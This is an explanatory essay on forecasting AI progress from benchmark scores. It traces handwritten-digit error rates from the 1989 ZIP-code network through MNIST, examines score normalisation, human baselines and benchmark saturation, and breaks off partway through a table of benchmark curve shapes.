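# Extrapolating machine-learning progress from handwritten digits to frontier language models, and the limits of doing so

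## The argument from two decades of rising test scores

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely by testing AI systems, and a common way to forecast AI is to extrapolate past scores. *The brief history of artificial intelligence*, an article for general readers that Max Roser published in Our World in Data in December 2022, charts such scores over "the last two decades", on tests ranging from handwriting recognition to language understanding. Each test has its own curve, rescaled so that it starts at a common low point and reaches zero when a system matches the people who took the same test. Every curve has crossed zero by the right-hand edge of the chart.

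Readers tend to conclude that machines have overtaken people at one skill after another and will continue to do so. ZME Science, a popular science site, presented the same five domains as places where AI had exceeded human ability, though it added that AI can still fail spectacularly outside tests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, went much further in June 2024. He reprinted the graphic in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness, and argued that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, a claim that he wrote "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Kannegieter (2024) replied two months later in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the assumptions behind those lines needed more scrutiny.

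### How the tests work

Most of the recent systems on such charts are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the program's errors on examples. A language model is a neural network that has learned from text to predict which word comes next. With enough text, it learns, for example, how likely "home" is to appear next to "run" (Henshall, 2023, *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*).

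A program could score well on its training examples by storing the answers, so researchers split their data into a training set, from which the system learns, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network to read digits from US mail. In a companion paper, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues report using 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits for training, and 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits for testing. Both sets contained some ambiguous and mislabelled digits, so even a system that read every digit correctly would not have achieved a perfect test score.

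A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The error rate is the share of items a system gets wrong. The frontier score is the best score any system had reached by a given date. A line of frontier scores can only rise or stay flat, so we can learn about progress only from how fast it rises and where it stops rising.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best systems' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The standard error is roughly the amount by which chance alone would move the gap. The index is near 1 when chance could explain the whole gap and near 0 when it could not. The paper calculates the standard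 error as if a test of n items had only √n, so that a few enormous tests do not distort the comparison across benchmarks.

Suppose a test has 10,000 items and the best system scores 90%. If the fifth-best scores 80%, R is 2 and the index is about 0.02. If the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is about 0.81, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above.

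The index only detects whether the top systems' scores are close together. Five systems that all score 30% would also produce a high value, but Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since a new kind of system may still score well above the others. They also distinguish saturation from reaching the human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test, because systems can pass that baseline and still differ measurably from one another. A flat curve on a chart like Roser's may therefore mean that the systems have stopped improving, or that their scores are too close to the test's maximum to show further improvement.

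### From ZIP codes to the tests of 2025 and 2026

The 1989 network read 95% of its test items correctly, according to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*. MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits, dates from the 1990s and is among the oldest tests in the current version of Roser's chart, Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, where the data start in 1998. ImageNet, from 2009, tests whether a system can name the object in a photograph.

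The sequence of tests moves to language with GLUE (2018), a bundle of tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Its makers thought it beyond the methods of the day, but Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Dynabench* that it saturated within a year. MMLU followed in 2020 with questions from many academic subjects, and Aschenbrenner puts the best models at about 90% on it three years later. No single test has taken its place since. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 benchmarks in the reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The newer ones include agentic tasks, in which a system must carry out a series of actions rather than give one answer.

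Reading a digit and taking a law exam have little in common as tasks, and they belong in one series mainly because the method is similar. In *Deep Neural Nets*, Andrej Karpathy revisits the 1989 paper after 33 years and finds that it "reads remarkably modern". He describes it as having a dataset, a network of only 1,000 neurons, a training procedure, and error rates on training and test sets.

Interpolation estimates a value between measured points in such a series, and extrapolation estimates a value beyond the last one. Given frontier scores on one test for 2015 and 2017, a guess for 2016 cannot be far off because the true value must lie between the two, whereas a guess for 2030 has no later score to bound it.

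### Five steps from the chart to the forecast

Getting from past scores to future AI takes five steps:

1. Scores rose.
2. Scores on different tests can be compared.
3. A curve fits them.
4. The causes behind the curve will persist.
5. The score stands for ability.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold. Hardly anyone disputes that scores rose over the whole period, but the evidence for a rise within a single stretch of a curve is weaker. A new record that beats the old one by less than the standard error may be luck, and a frontier score keeps every record, including the lucky ones.

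Roser himself gives the main caution about comparability. In his chart, machines appear to have caught up with people much faster on newer skills than on older ones, but he warns in a footnote against making too much of this. The apparent speed depends partly on when researchers began comparing machines with people. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, its curve would look much slower, even if the systems were the same.

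Curve-fitting has a different weakness. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so a rising straight line cannot describe it for long. A test used for only a short time also yields few data points, and several curves that predict quite different future scores will usually fit them.

Even a curve that fits past scores perfectly describes only the past. To extend it, a forecaster needs a reason to think that whatever raised the scores will keep raising them. Henshall gives the usual reason, which is that progress comes from computing power, data and better algorithms, and the experts he interviewed expected all three to keep contributing for at least the next few years. But Roser cites an estimate that growth in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system) will fall back to a slower rate, most probably in the early 2030s. If that also slowed the rise in scores,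 the forecast would be wrong even though the curve still fit every past score.

There is some support for giving these inputs more weight than the scores. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see predictive signal in compute trends, capital investment and scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its size, data or training compute. They write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Their report is a review of methods for the research organisation RAND, with text that language models drafted and researchers checked, so it is more a summary of the field than new evidence.

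The optimistic reading also depends on the step from score to ability. Roser's data come from Kiela and colleagues, who drew nearly the opposite lesson from them. They wrote in 2021 that models with superhuman scores "fail on simple challenge examples and falter in real-world scenarios", and they blamed accidental patterns in the tests, which made the tests easier than the skills they were meant to represent. For example, models that scored above 90% on two standard tests of deciding whether one sentence follows from another could not get past 50% on items that people had written specifically to fool such models. The result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a high score can greatly overstate the skill a test is named after.

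If a step in the argument fails, the forecast could also be too low. A saturated test can't show further improvement, and the chart leaves out abilities that nobody has built a test for yet.

### Roser's conclusion and Erdil's objection

Roser's conclusion is more careful than others' use of his chart. After the test scores, he presents a second chart showing the training compute of AI systems since 1950, then a forecast that AI researcher Ajeya Cotra based on that kind of trend. She gave a 50% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would exist by 2040. After discussing her forecast, Roser writes that "There are no signs that these trends are hitting any limits anytime soon." In the next sentence, he identifies investment in AI and training compute as the fundamental trends.

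So the claim is about what goes into AI systems, as of late 2022. It bears on whether the causes of progress will persist, but doesn't settle the shape of the score curves. Roser is quite guarded about the systems themselves. He calls their performance outside standardised tests mixed, and he leaves open whether progress in language will slow down or even end. The lack of visible limits is also fairly weak evidence for a forecast, because a trend that will level off may show no sign of it while still rising.

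Ege Erdil argues that extrapolation tends to underestimate future AI progress. Erdil's (2025) article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two methods of forecasting. One extrapolates from past capabilities and their rate of change. The economist Robin Hanson did this in 2012, when he asked AI experts how much of the way to human-level ability the field had covered in 20 years; at that pace, the rest would take a century or longer. The other method estimates how difficult a task is in itself, based on what the human brain needs to do it, how much training data exists, and how hard it is to check whether an attempt succeeded. Ray Kurzweil used this method in 1999. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, assumed that chips would keep improving at their usual rate, and predicted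 human-level AI in 2029.

Erdil grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. But there is no trend to extend for tasks that AI cannot do at all, and forecasters end up imagining a better version of what they already have. He points to a 2016 table by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do, which omits programming, mathematics, image generation and reading comprehension. He finds the same habit in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that large language models (LLMs) could affect about 20% of tasks and that 23% of those would be worth automating, then applied a cost saving to that share. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for "LLMs, but better" and far too low for systems that will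 do things current ones cannot.

The same objection applies to Roser's chart, because it includes only tests that somebody has built and run systems on. When Erdil wrote, remote work and robotics had no good benchmarks. He argues that if they had, systems would have scored very poorly, and a straight line through those scores might not have reached saturation for decades or even centuries.

In place of a trend he offers an existence proof. The brain performs these tasks, so the brain's resources must be enough to perform them:

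- about 10^15 operations a second while running;
- about 10^24 operations for training, which is that rate kept up for the billion seconds or so that a person lives before the age of 30;
- as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning;
- a learning algorithm small enough to fit in the genome, which evolution found with far less than 10^45 operations of search.

Erdil judges that developers can already match all of this on most tasks, except for the algorithm. He assumes that the computation needed to find a good enough one is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 orders of magnitude between what the field has used so far, at most about 10^30 operations, and 10^45. If the field's cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true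 figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are uncertain. Lowering the upper limit from 10^45 to 10^40 gives 30% instead of 20%. The even spread across orders of magnitude is also an assumption, which Erdil adopts as a conservative choice because he sees no simple way to narrow the range. The thousandfold growth in computation by 2030 is itself an extrapolation. Reasoning from task difficulty does not require comparing test scores or fitting curves to them, but it still gives a date only if the growth in computing continues.

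## Handwritten digits from 1989 to the end of the benchmark

The first step of the argument is that scores rose, and handwritten digits provide an unusually long record for checking it. Researchers reported error rates from 1989 onwards, and from the mid-1990s most used the same 10,000 test images. The error rate fell from 5% on the earlier test to a claimed 0.09% on the later one. But the two tests used different images, and by the end a system could set a new record by reading two more digits correctly than the previous best system.

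### The ZIP-code network

The 1989 network learned from ZIP codes on envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal Service contractors found the ZIP codes and separated them into digits, and LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to 16 by 16 pixels.

If every unit in a network has its own weight for every pixel, the network must learn what a stroke looks like separately for each part of the image. LeCun and colleagues avoided this by making units share weights. Each unit in the first layer receives a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and a group of 64 units covering different patches uses the same 25 weights, so they all respond to the same feature wherever it appears. This design is called a convolutional network. The first layer has 12 of these groups, and the second layer combines their outputs in a similar way. Two layers without weight sharing then produce ten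 numbers, one for each digit, and the highest is the network's answer. Because of the sharing, the network's 64,660 connections need only 9,760 adjustable numbers.

Training took 23 passes through the data and three days on a Sun workstation. The network then misread 10 of the 7,291 training digits (0.14%) and 102 of the 2,007 test digits (5.0%). An ordinary network with 10,690 connections and no weight sharing misread 8.1% of the test digits, so the gain came from the design rather than from more adjustable weights. LeCun and colleagues also remarked that the method handled this larger task far better than extrapolating from small, artificial problems would have suggested.

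They blamed most of the errors on how the ZIP codes had been split into digits. They also calculated that the network would have to reject 12.1% of digits, leaving them for a person to read, to get the error rate on the rest down to 1%. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a 1% error rate with about 9% of digits rejected. That 1% is sometimes quoted alone, but it leaves out the hardest digits, so it shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as the 5.0%.

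### From ZIP codes to MNIST

LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that they began with 1,200 digits written by 12 cooperative friends, but dropped that set as "too easy" once their systems passed 99% accuracy. In the ZIP-code set that followed, errors in cutting out the digits had ruined about 2% of the test examples, which limited the accuracy any system could reach. Two people who read the test set got 2.5% wrong on average. The test set was also so small that when error rates approached 3%, or about 60 digits, the researchers no longer trusted the differences between systems. The Postal Service had asked them not to distribute the set, so other groups cut up the ZIP codes themselves and there was no common test.

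The replacement came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published two collections of digits. Census Bureau employees wrote the first neatly, and NIST intended it for training. High-school students wrote the second much less carefully, and NIST used it as the test. Entrants in a 1992 competition found that systems trained on the employees' digits did far worse on the students'. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that they mixed the two collections so that results would not depend on which one a system had learned from.

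They sorted the students' digits by writer and put those from 250 writers into a new training set and those from the other 250 into a new test set. They filled each set up to 60,000 images with employees' digits, scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and centred it in an image of 28 by 28. No writer appears in both sets. They released all of the training images but only 10,000 of the test images as MNIST, short for Modified NIST.

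MNIST is easier than the ZIP-code set. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people can recognise essentially every digit in MNIST, whereas a noticeable share of the ZIP-code digits look unrecognisable. LeNet-1, a small convolutional network that the Bell Labs group had designed for the ZIP-code digits, got 1.7% of MNIST wrong. A chart that joins the two sets would make the drop from 5.0% to 1.7% look like several years of progress, even though LeNet-1 also had eight times as many training images and a cleaner test.

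### Error rates on MNIST

LeCun and colleagues list dozens of results up to 2012 on the MNIST website. The figures in all but the last two rows of the table below come from that list. Many of the 1998 figures originally come from *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues.

| Year | Method | Error rate | Digits misread out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
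| 1998 | Linear classifier | 12.0% | 1,200 |
| 1998 | Nearest neighbour on raw pixels | 5.0% | 500 |
| 1998 | LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 0.95% | 95 |
| 1998 | Support-vector machine with distorted examples | 0.8% | 80 |
| 1998 | Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% | 70 |
| 2002 | Support-vector machine with shifted examples | 0.56% | 56 |
| 2003 | Convolutional network with distorted examples | 0.4% | 40 |
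| 2007 | Nearest neighbour that allows for deformation | 0.52% | 52 |
| 2010 | Six-layer network without shared weights | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2011 | Committee of 7 convolutional networks | 0.27% | 27 |
| 2012 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks | 0.23% | 23 |
| 2013 | Networks trained with DropConnect | 0.21% | 21 |
| Later | Ensemble of convolutional networks | 0.09% (claimed) | 9 |

A linear classifier has one weight per pixel for each of the ten digits, adds up the weighted pixels, and picks the digit with the highest total. A nearest-neighbour method stores the training images and labels a new image according to the stored ones it most resembles. A support-vector machine finds the boundary between two classes that stays as far as possible from the examples on either side. A committee, or ensemble, combines the outputs of several networks into one answer. DropConnect switches off random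 connections in a network during training.

The error rates of these methods stayed close for years. In the mid-1990s, LeCun and colleagues measured error rates of 0.7% for the three combined networks and 0.9% for LeNet-5, against 1.1% for both a support-vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method. The support-vector machine had no built-in knowledge of images, and would have done equally well if the pixels had been scrambled in the same way in every picture. By 2002 a support-vector machine had the lowest error on the creators' list. Keysers (2007) collected published results in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* and found a support-vector machine from Hitachi tied with a convolutional network from Microsoft at 0.42%.

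Keysers concluded that the choice of algorithm mattered somewhat less than how a system dealt with variation in handwriting. All four leading systems he examined accounted for this variation, either by adding distorted copies of the training digits or by allowing an image to bend slightly before comparing it with another. Results on the creators' list support his conclusion. One network with 800 hidden units had an error rate of 1.6% when trained on the original digits, 1.1% with slanted and stretched copies added, and 0.7% with elastically distorted copies added. Handling variation in a similar way reduced the error rate of nearest-neighbour methods from 5.0% on raw pixels to 0.52%.

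The best results on MNIST came from a series of different improvements, several of which also worked for rival methods. Later records came from larger networks, and then from combining many networks. A forecaster who extends the trend has to assume that researchers will keep finding new improvements after the latest one stops yielding gains, and no single method's curve can support that assumption.

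Digit recognizers also improved in ways that a chart of error rates doesn't show. When LeCun and colleagues replaced the last layer of LeNet-4 with another method, the error rate stayed at 1.1%, but the share of digits that the system had to reject to reach 0.5% error on the rest fell from 1.8% to 1.4%. A bank or post office might well care more about this rejection rate than about the overall error rate.

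### Extending the curve to 2026

Since a straight line would eventually take the error rate below zero, the usual alternative is to assume that the error falls by the same proportion each year. If it goes from E₀ to E₁ in t years, it halves every

t × ln 2 / ln(E₀/E₁) years.

The error rate fell from 0.7% in 1998 to 0.23% in 2012, halving about every 8.7 years (14 × ln 2 / ln(0.7/0.23)). At that pace, it would reach about 0.08% in 2026, or 8 misread digits out of 10,000.

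The halving time and the projection depend on which years are included. Combined networks had already reached 0.7% error in the mid-1990s, before MNIST was publicly released in 1998. If the curve starts in 1995, the error halves every 10.6 years and the projection for 2026 is 0.09%. Progress also slowed within the period, with the halving time rising from about 6 years between 1998 and 2003 to about 11 years between 2003 and 2012.

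Still, the projection looks rather good, since the two versions of the curve predict 8 or 9 errors and the lowest claimed result is 9. With only 10,000 test digits, this is weak evidence that the error falls at a steady rate, though the same match on a larger test would be decent evidence.

### Sampling error and doubtful labels

Suppose a system would misread 0.2% of all digits of this kind. On random samples of 10,000, it would misread 20 on average. The standard error of an error rate p on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 0.045 percentage points, or 4.5 digits. About 95% of such samples would therefore give an error rate between roughly 0.11% and 0.29%, a range that includes the records of 2011, 2012 and 2013.

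The same noise affects the projection. If we treat the 70 errors of 1998 and the 23 errors of 2012 as independent counts, a 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 6 to 15 years. The projection for 2026 then runs from about 3 errors to 18, a range so wide that almost any result would fit. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both systems were tested on the same digits and a hard digit is likely to be hard for both.

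Yadav and Bottou (2019) point out in *Cold Case* that comparisons between two systems are more precise than this, because digits that both misread or both read correctly have no bearing on which is better. Let a be the number of digits that only the first system misreads and b the number that only the second misreads. By their approximate test, the first is worse with 95% confidence if a − b is at least 1.7 × √(a + b). Four extra errors are enough if b is 0.

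That is the gap between the records of 2011 and 2012. But the condition is hard to meet, and the approximation overstates the significance of such small differences. If two equally good systems disagreed on four digits, the first would be wrong on all four about 6% of the time, or once in 16. If the committee of 2012 also misread just a few digits that the committee of 2011 got right, a gap of four would be very weak evidence that the later committee was better.

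Real systems often misread different digits. Keysers compared the mistakes of four systems with error rates between 0.42% and 0.63% and found only eight digits that all four had misread, although more than 120 were misread by at least one. He then drew many random samples from the test set to see how often one system beat another. The convolutional network beat a support-vector machine, which had made 14 more errors on the full test set, in 96% of the samples. It beat a nearest-neighbour method, which had made 12 more errors than the network, in 92%. By the usual 5% standard, only the first difference is significant.

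Those eight digits make the projection for 2026 look odd, because a combination that used the right one of the four systems for each digit would have had an error rate of 0.08% in 2006. Nobody could have built that combination without knowing the answers, and Keysers's own, which used a majority vote, would have had an error rate of 0.35%. But for almost every digit in the test, at least one existing method already gave the right answer, so there was little left to learn from a new record.

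Some of the remaining digits are ambiguous. Keysers printed the difficult ones, which include shapes that could be a 3 or a 5, or a 4 or a 9. For one digit labeled 9, he thought a system that answered 4 might be preferable to one that answered 9. At least four other MNIST labels are wrong. If all four were in the test set, a perfect reader would still have an error rate of 0.04%, half the projected error for 2026. Below some error rate, a system can improve its score only by matching doubtful labels.

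The human baseline has the same problem. LeCun and colleagues estimated it at 0.2% error, but Keysers notes that nobody had measured it on the whole test set. Systems passed it at some point after 2012, but it is hard to say when because 0.23%, 0.21% and 0.2% are all within one standard error of each other.

### The 50,000 recovered digits

For more than twenty years, researchers used the same 10,000 MNIST test images to decide which methods to keep. MNIST has no separate set for choosing between versions of a system. Some groups held back part of the training data for this purpose, but others may not have. If a team tries many versions on the test set and reports the best one, some of its advantage will be luck. The same thing can happen across a whole field without any team cheating, because researchers build on the papers that report lower errors. This overfitting to the test set makes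 published errors too low.

The check would be to run the old methods on new digits from the same source. The 50,000 test images that LeCun, Cortes and Burges never released were ideal for this, but they had been lost, along with the exact steps for making them. So Yadav and Bottou rebuilt them from the original NIST scans. They started from a short published description and some old code, processed the scans, and used a matching algorithm to pair their images with the official training images. Then they studied the worst matches, corrected the procedure, and tried again.

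In the final version about 0.25% of the training images were one pixel out of place, and the rest were very close. To check that such flaws didn't matter, Yadav and Bottou trained a version of LeNet-5 on the official training set and tested it on both the official 10,000 test digits and their own copies of them. It scored 0.82% and 0.81%. On the 50,000 recovered digits it scored 1.08%. They repeated the comparison with older and newer methods:

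| Method, trained on the official training set | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support-vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18, a modern convolutional network | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11, a modern convolutional network | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Ensemble of three modern networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

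Every method did worse on the recovered digits, but their ranking hardly changed. The best system on the official test was also the best on the new one. Yadav and Bottou concluded that overfitting to the test set through repeated use is real but "far less severe than feared", and that a change in the kind of data is much more dangerous.

They attribute the stable order to the same pairing, in which systems are tested on the same digits. In their example, one system makes 200 errors and another makes 170, with 40 errors made only by the first and 10 made only by the second. The second system's lead remains convincing after a correction for repeated use of the test set, even if this is one of more than 4,500 such comparisons. But after just 50 experiments, the first system's error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point in either direction, which is more than the difference between the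 two systems' error rates.

Overfitting may not have caused the whole gap. If the official 10,000 digits happened to be slightly easier than the rest, every method would do worse on the new ones, so the seven rows are not seven independent confirmations of overfitting. Nearest neighbour has very little to tune and still lost 0.24 points. Yadav and Bottou also found that nearly half of the official test set came from only 48 Census Bureau employees, whose neat digits contribute few errors. They report that these digits are in the second half of the test set, but according to the MNIST website the cleaner digits are in the first half.

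Reconstructing the images also showed that a rounding error had left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. Any system trained on MNIST can benefit from this error because the test digits are off centre too. A system trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the official test. A low error on MNIST therefore reflects partly skill at reading digits and partly familiarity with how one group processed its images in the 1990s.

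The recovered digits change the level of the extrapolated error rate more than its rate of decline. LeNet-5 and the best ensemble both made about a third more errors on them, so the ratio between their error rates is about 3.4 on both tests. If error rates rise by the same proportion for the systems in the halving calculation, the halving time remains 8.7 years and the projection for 2026 rises from 8 errors in 10,000 to 10. Either projection has a sampling error of about 3 in 10,000.

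## Putting different tests on one chart

Scores for recognizing digits and answering law-exam questions have no common unit, so a chart that shows both has to convert them first. Our World in Data uses converted scores from Kiela and colleagues, who drew the original chart in 2021. Kiela and three co-authors extended it in 2023 on the blog of the AI company Contextual AI. The conversion formula uses two reference scores, one for an early system and one for people. Changing either can change how steep a curve looks and when it crosses the line for human performance.

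### The normalisation formula

For a result X, the normalised score is

(X − human) / |start − human|

The start is the best system's score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference without its sign, so the starting system gets −1 and people get 0. Our World in Data uses a scale 100 times larger, which puts the starting system at −100.

A normalised score of −50 means systems have closed half the gap between the starting system and people. The score doesn't show how wide the gap was, so a gap of forty percentage points on one test takes up the same height on the chart as a gap of half a point on another.

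MNIST shows how much the start matters. In 2003 a convolutional network read 99.6% of the test digits correctly. With LeCun and colleagues' human baseline of 99.8% and a start of 88%, which is the accuracy of the linear classifier of 1998, the network's normalised score is

(99.6 − 99.8) / |88 − 99.8| = −0.2 / 11.8 ≈ −0.017,

or −1.7 on Our World in Data's scale. But 88% was far from the best early result. A support-vector machine reached 99.2% in the same year, and three combined networks reached 99.3%. Kiela and colleagues don't state which starting score they used for MNIST, in 2021 or in 2023. Their rule points to 99.3%, while Our World in Data's description of −100 as "initial performance" could easily make a reader think of the simplest system.

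| Human baseline | Start at 88% | Start at 99.2% | Start at 99.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | −1.7 | −33 | −40 |
| 98.5% | +10 | +157 | +138 |

Every number in the table describes the same network with the same 40 errors. In the top row, the network has either almost caught up with people or still has 40% of the way to go, depending on the starting system. In the bottom row, it is above the human line for every starting system. The formula also fails in the two right-hand columns of that row, because the starting system already beats people and so scores +100 instead of −100.

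The chart also magnifies random variation in scores when the starting score is close to the human baseline. A 99.6% score on 10,000 digits has a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points, which is half a unit on the chart if the starting score is 88%, but 13 units if it is 99.3%.

The height of a perfect score on the chart also varies. On MNIST, it would appear at +1.7 with the lowest of the three starting scores and at +40 with the highest. On a test where people score 80% and the starting system scores 60%, it would appear at +100. So two curves that flatten at very different heights above zero may both have reached a perfect score.

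### Human error rates on digits

Researchers compared machines with people well before any test on the chart existed. *Experiments with Highleyman's Data* (Munson, Duda and Hart, 1968) estimated the minimum human error rate on a set of hand-printed characters and suggested it as a standard for machines. At the time, general statistical methods misread 42% to 60% of those characters. The minimum human error rate is a stricter standard than the average, but Kiela's formula works with either.

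The ZIP-code digits have three published human error rates on the same 2,007 test images: 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%. The 2.5% comes from a 1991 company report. Chaaban and Scheessele (2007), in *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, tried to obtain the report, but neither of its authors could produce a copy. The 1.51% comes from a 2002 study in which four people wrote their answers on printed sheets of about 120 digits each. Chaaban and Scheessele object that the other digits on a sheet may have helped people with a difficult one, and that somebody then had to read the handwritten answers.

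In Chaaban and Scheessele's own experiment, four students saw one digit at a time on a screen and clicked on an answer. Three of them made 47 errors each and the fourth made 65, for an average error rate of 2.57%. Removing four digits with wrong labels lowered the average to 2.37%. Chaaban and Scheessele attribute the 2002 study's lower figure to its design. They may be right, but the gap could also be due to chance. Each study had four people, and the two averages differ by 0.86 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.9 points between Chaaban and Scheessele's best and worst students.

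There is much less evidence for the MNIST figure. LeCun and colleagues did not explain how they arrived at their estimate of 0.2%, which is less than a tenth of the rate Chaaban and Scheessele measured on ZIP codes. Cleaner images must account for some of the difference, but the informal estimate may also be too low. NIST also had people classify characters from its 1992 competition, and about half of MNIST's digits come from that competition's test set.

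If MNIST's human baseline were 98.5%, roughly the result of the 2002 study, machines would have passed people by the mid-1990s, before the test was publicly released. With a baseline of 99.8%, they passed people after 2012. The human error rate should come from the same set of digits the machines were tested on, but researchers sometimes mix results from different sets. Chaaban and Scheessele introduce their experiment by citing a machine accuracy of 99.58%, which matches the Hitachi system's result on MNIST, so they were probably comparing machines on MNIST's easier digits with people on harder ones.

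The chart also compares frontier scores from the best of many systems with a human baseline that is often the average of a few people working alone. Using the best of Chaaban and Scheessele's students instead of the average would lower the human error rate only from 2.57% to 2.34%. On a law or medical exam, where an expert knows far more than an average test-taker, the same choice could change the human baseline substantially.

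### Whether benchmarks fall faster than they used to

Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models once took decades to pass human performance on a benchmark but now routinely did so within a few years. Their follow-up at Contextual AI adds that the language test GLUE saturated in less than a year, and that its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, saturated even faster.

The same post reports that the curves for later language tests were slightly less steep. Earlier systems had usually trained on examples made for the benchmark, but researchers had begun to test models on tasks they had seen few or no examples of. A curve's slope depends partly on how much preparation the rules allow, so the gentler curves that followed the steep ones of 2018 and 2019 reflect a change in the rules rather than a slowdown in progress.

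MNIST illustrates Roser's caveat that apparent speed depends on when people began to measure. If the curve starts at 99.3% in 1998 and the human baseline is 99.8%, it climbs from −100 to −2 in the 15 years to 2013, when the record was 99.79%. If LeCun and colleagues had instead released the same images in 2007, when the best system scored 99.6%, the curve would have climbed from −100 to −5 in six years. The systems, images and people are the same in both cases, but the later release makes progress look more than twice as fast.

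The date at which we look back creates a similar illusion. If every benchmark, old or new, had an equal chance of lasting any whole number of years from 1 to 20, all the benchmarks from 1998 would have fallen by 2023, after 10.5 years on average. Of those from 2018, only the ones with lifetimes of five years or less would have fallen, after three years on average. A chart of fallen benchmarks would show lifetimes shrinking by more than two-thirds although nothing had changed. Listing benchmarks when they come out and continuing to count the ones that survive avoids this problem.

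Charts of famous benchmarks tend to show tests on which progress was already possible, because a test that current systems fail completely gives researchers little to publish and is less likely to become well known. Our World in Data's chart has 12 benchmarks, while *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 for language and computer vision. Only 1,935 of those had results from at least three different dates.

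The lifetimes of two tests are hard to compare when the replacement is harder than the original. If the new test is much harder and systems master it just as quickly, they are improving faster than one would infer from the two lifetimes. But the makers of a replacement may set it only slightly above what current systems can do, and then it will have a short life even if progress is slow.

### Benchmark lifetimes in 2025 and 2026

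FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is hard to reconcile with the view that short test lifetimes are only an illusion. The best system scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The rise took 14 months, and the starting score was too low for the problems to have been just beyond the reach of existing systems.

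The two scores come from slightly different tests. The original tier had 50 problems, and the corrected version has 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath were faulty. If Tier 4 had the same share, and the best system of July 2025 had solved every faulty problem without getting credit, its true score would still have been only about 47%. The corrections may have exaggerated the rise, but they can't account for most of it.

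ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Six months later, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, the software that passes the task to the model and carries out its actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. With a start of 0.5% and a human baseline of 100%, the normalised scores are −37 and −0.1. Depending on the harness, the same model tested at the same time is therefore either level with people or short of them by more than a third of the original gap. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other systems.

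Both tests began near zero, so Roser's caveat applies to them less than to a test that begins at 99.3%. They are strong evidence that some difficult benchmarks now fall within about a year, but weaker evidence that the typical benchmark does, since people hear about tests like FrontierMath partly because they fell so suddenly.

### Two studies of many benchmarks

Ott and colleagues looked for typical shapes among the curves of record scores on their 3,765 benchmarks. They kept only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. (Some benchmarks have several curves because researchers score them in more than one way.) An algorithm that groups curves by shape then sorted them into three clusters:

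| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
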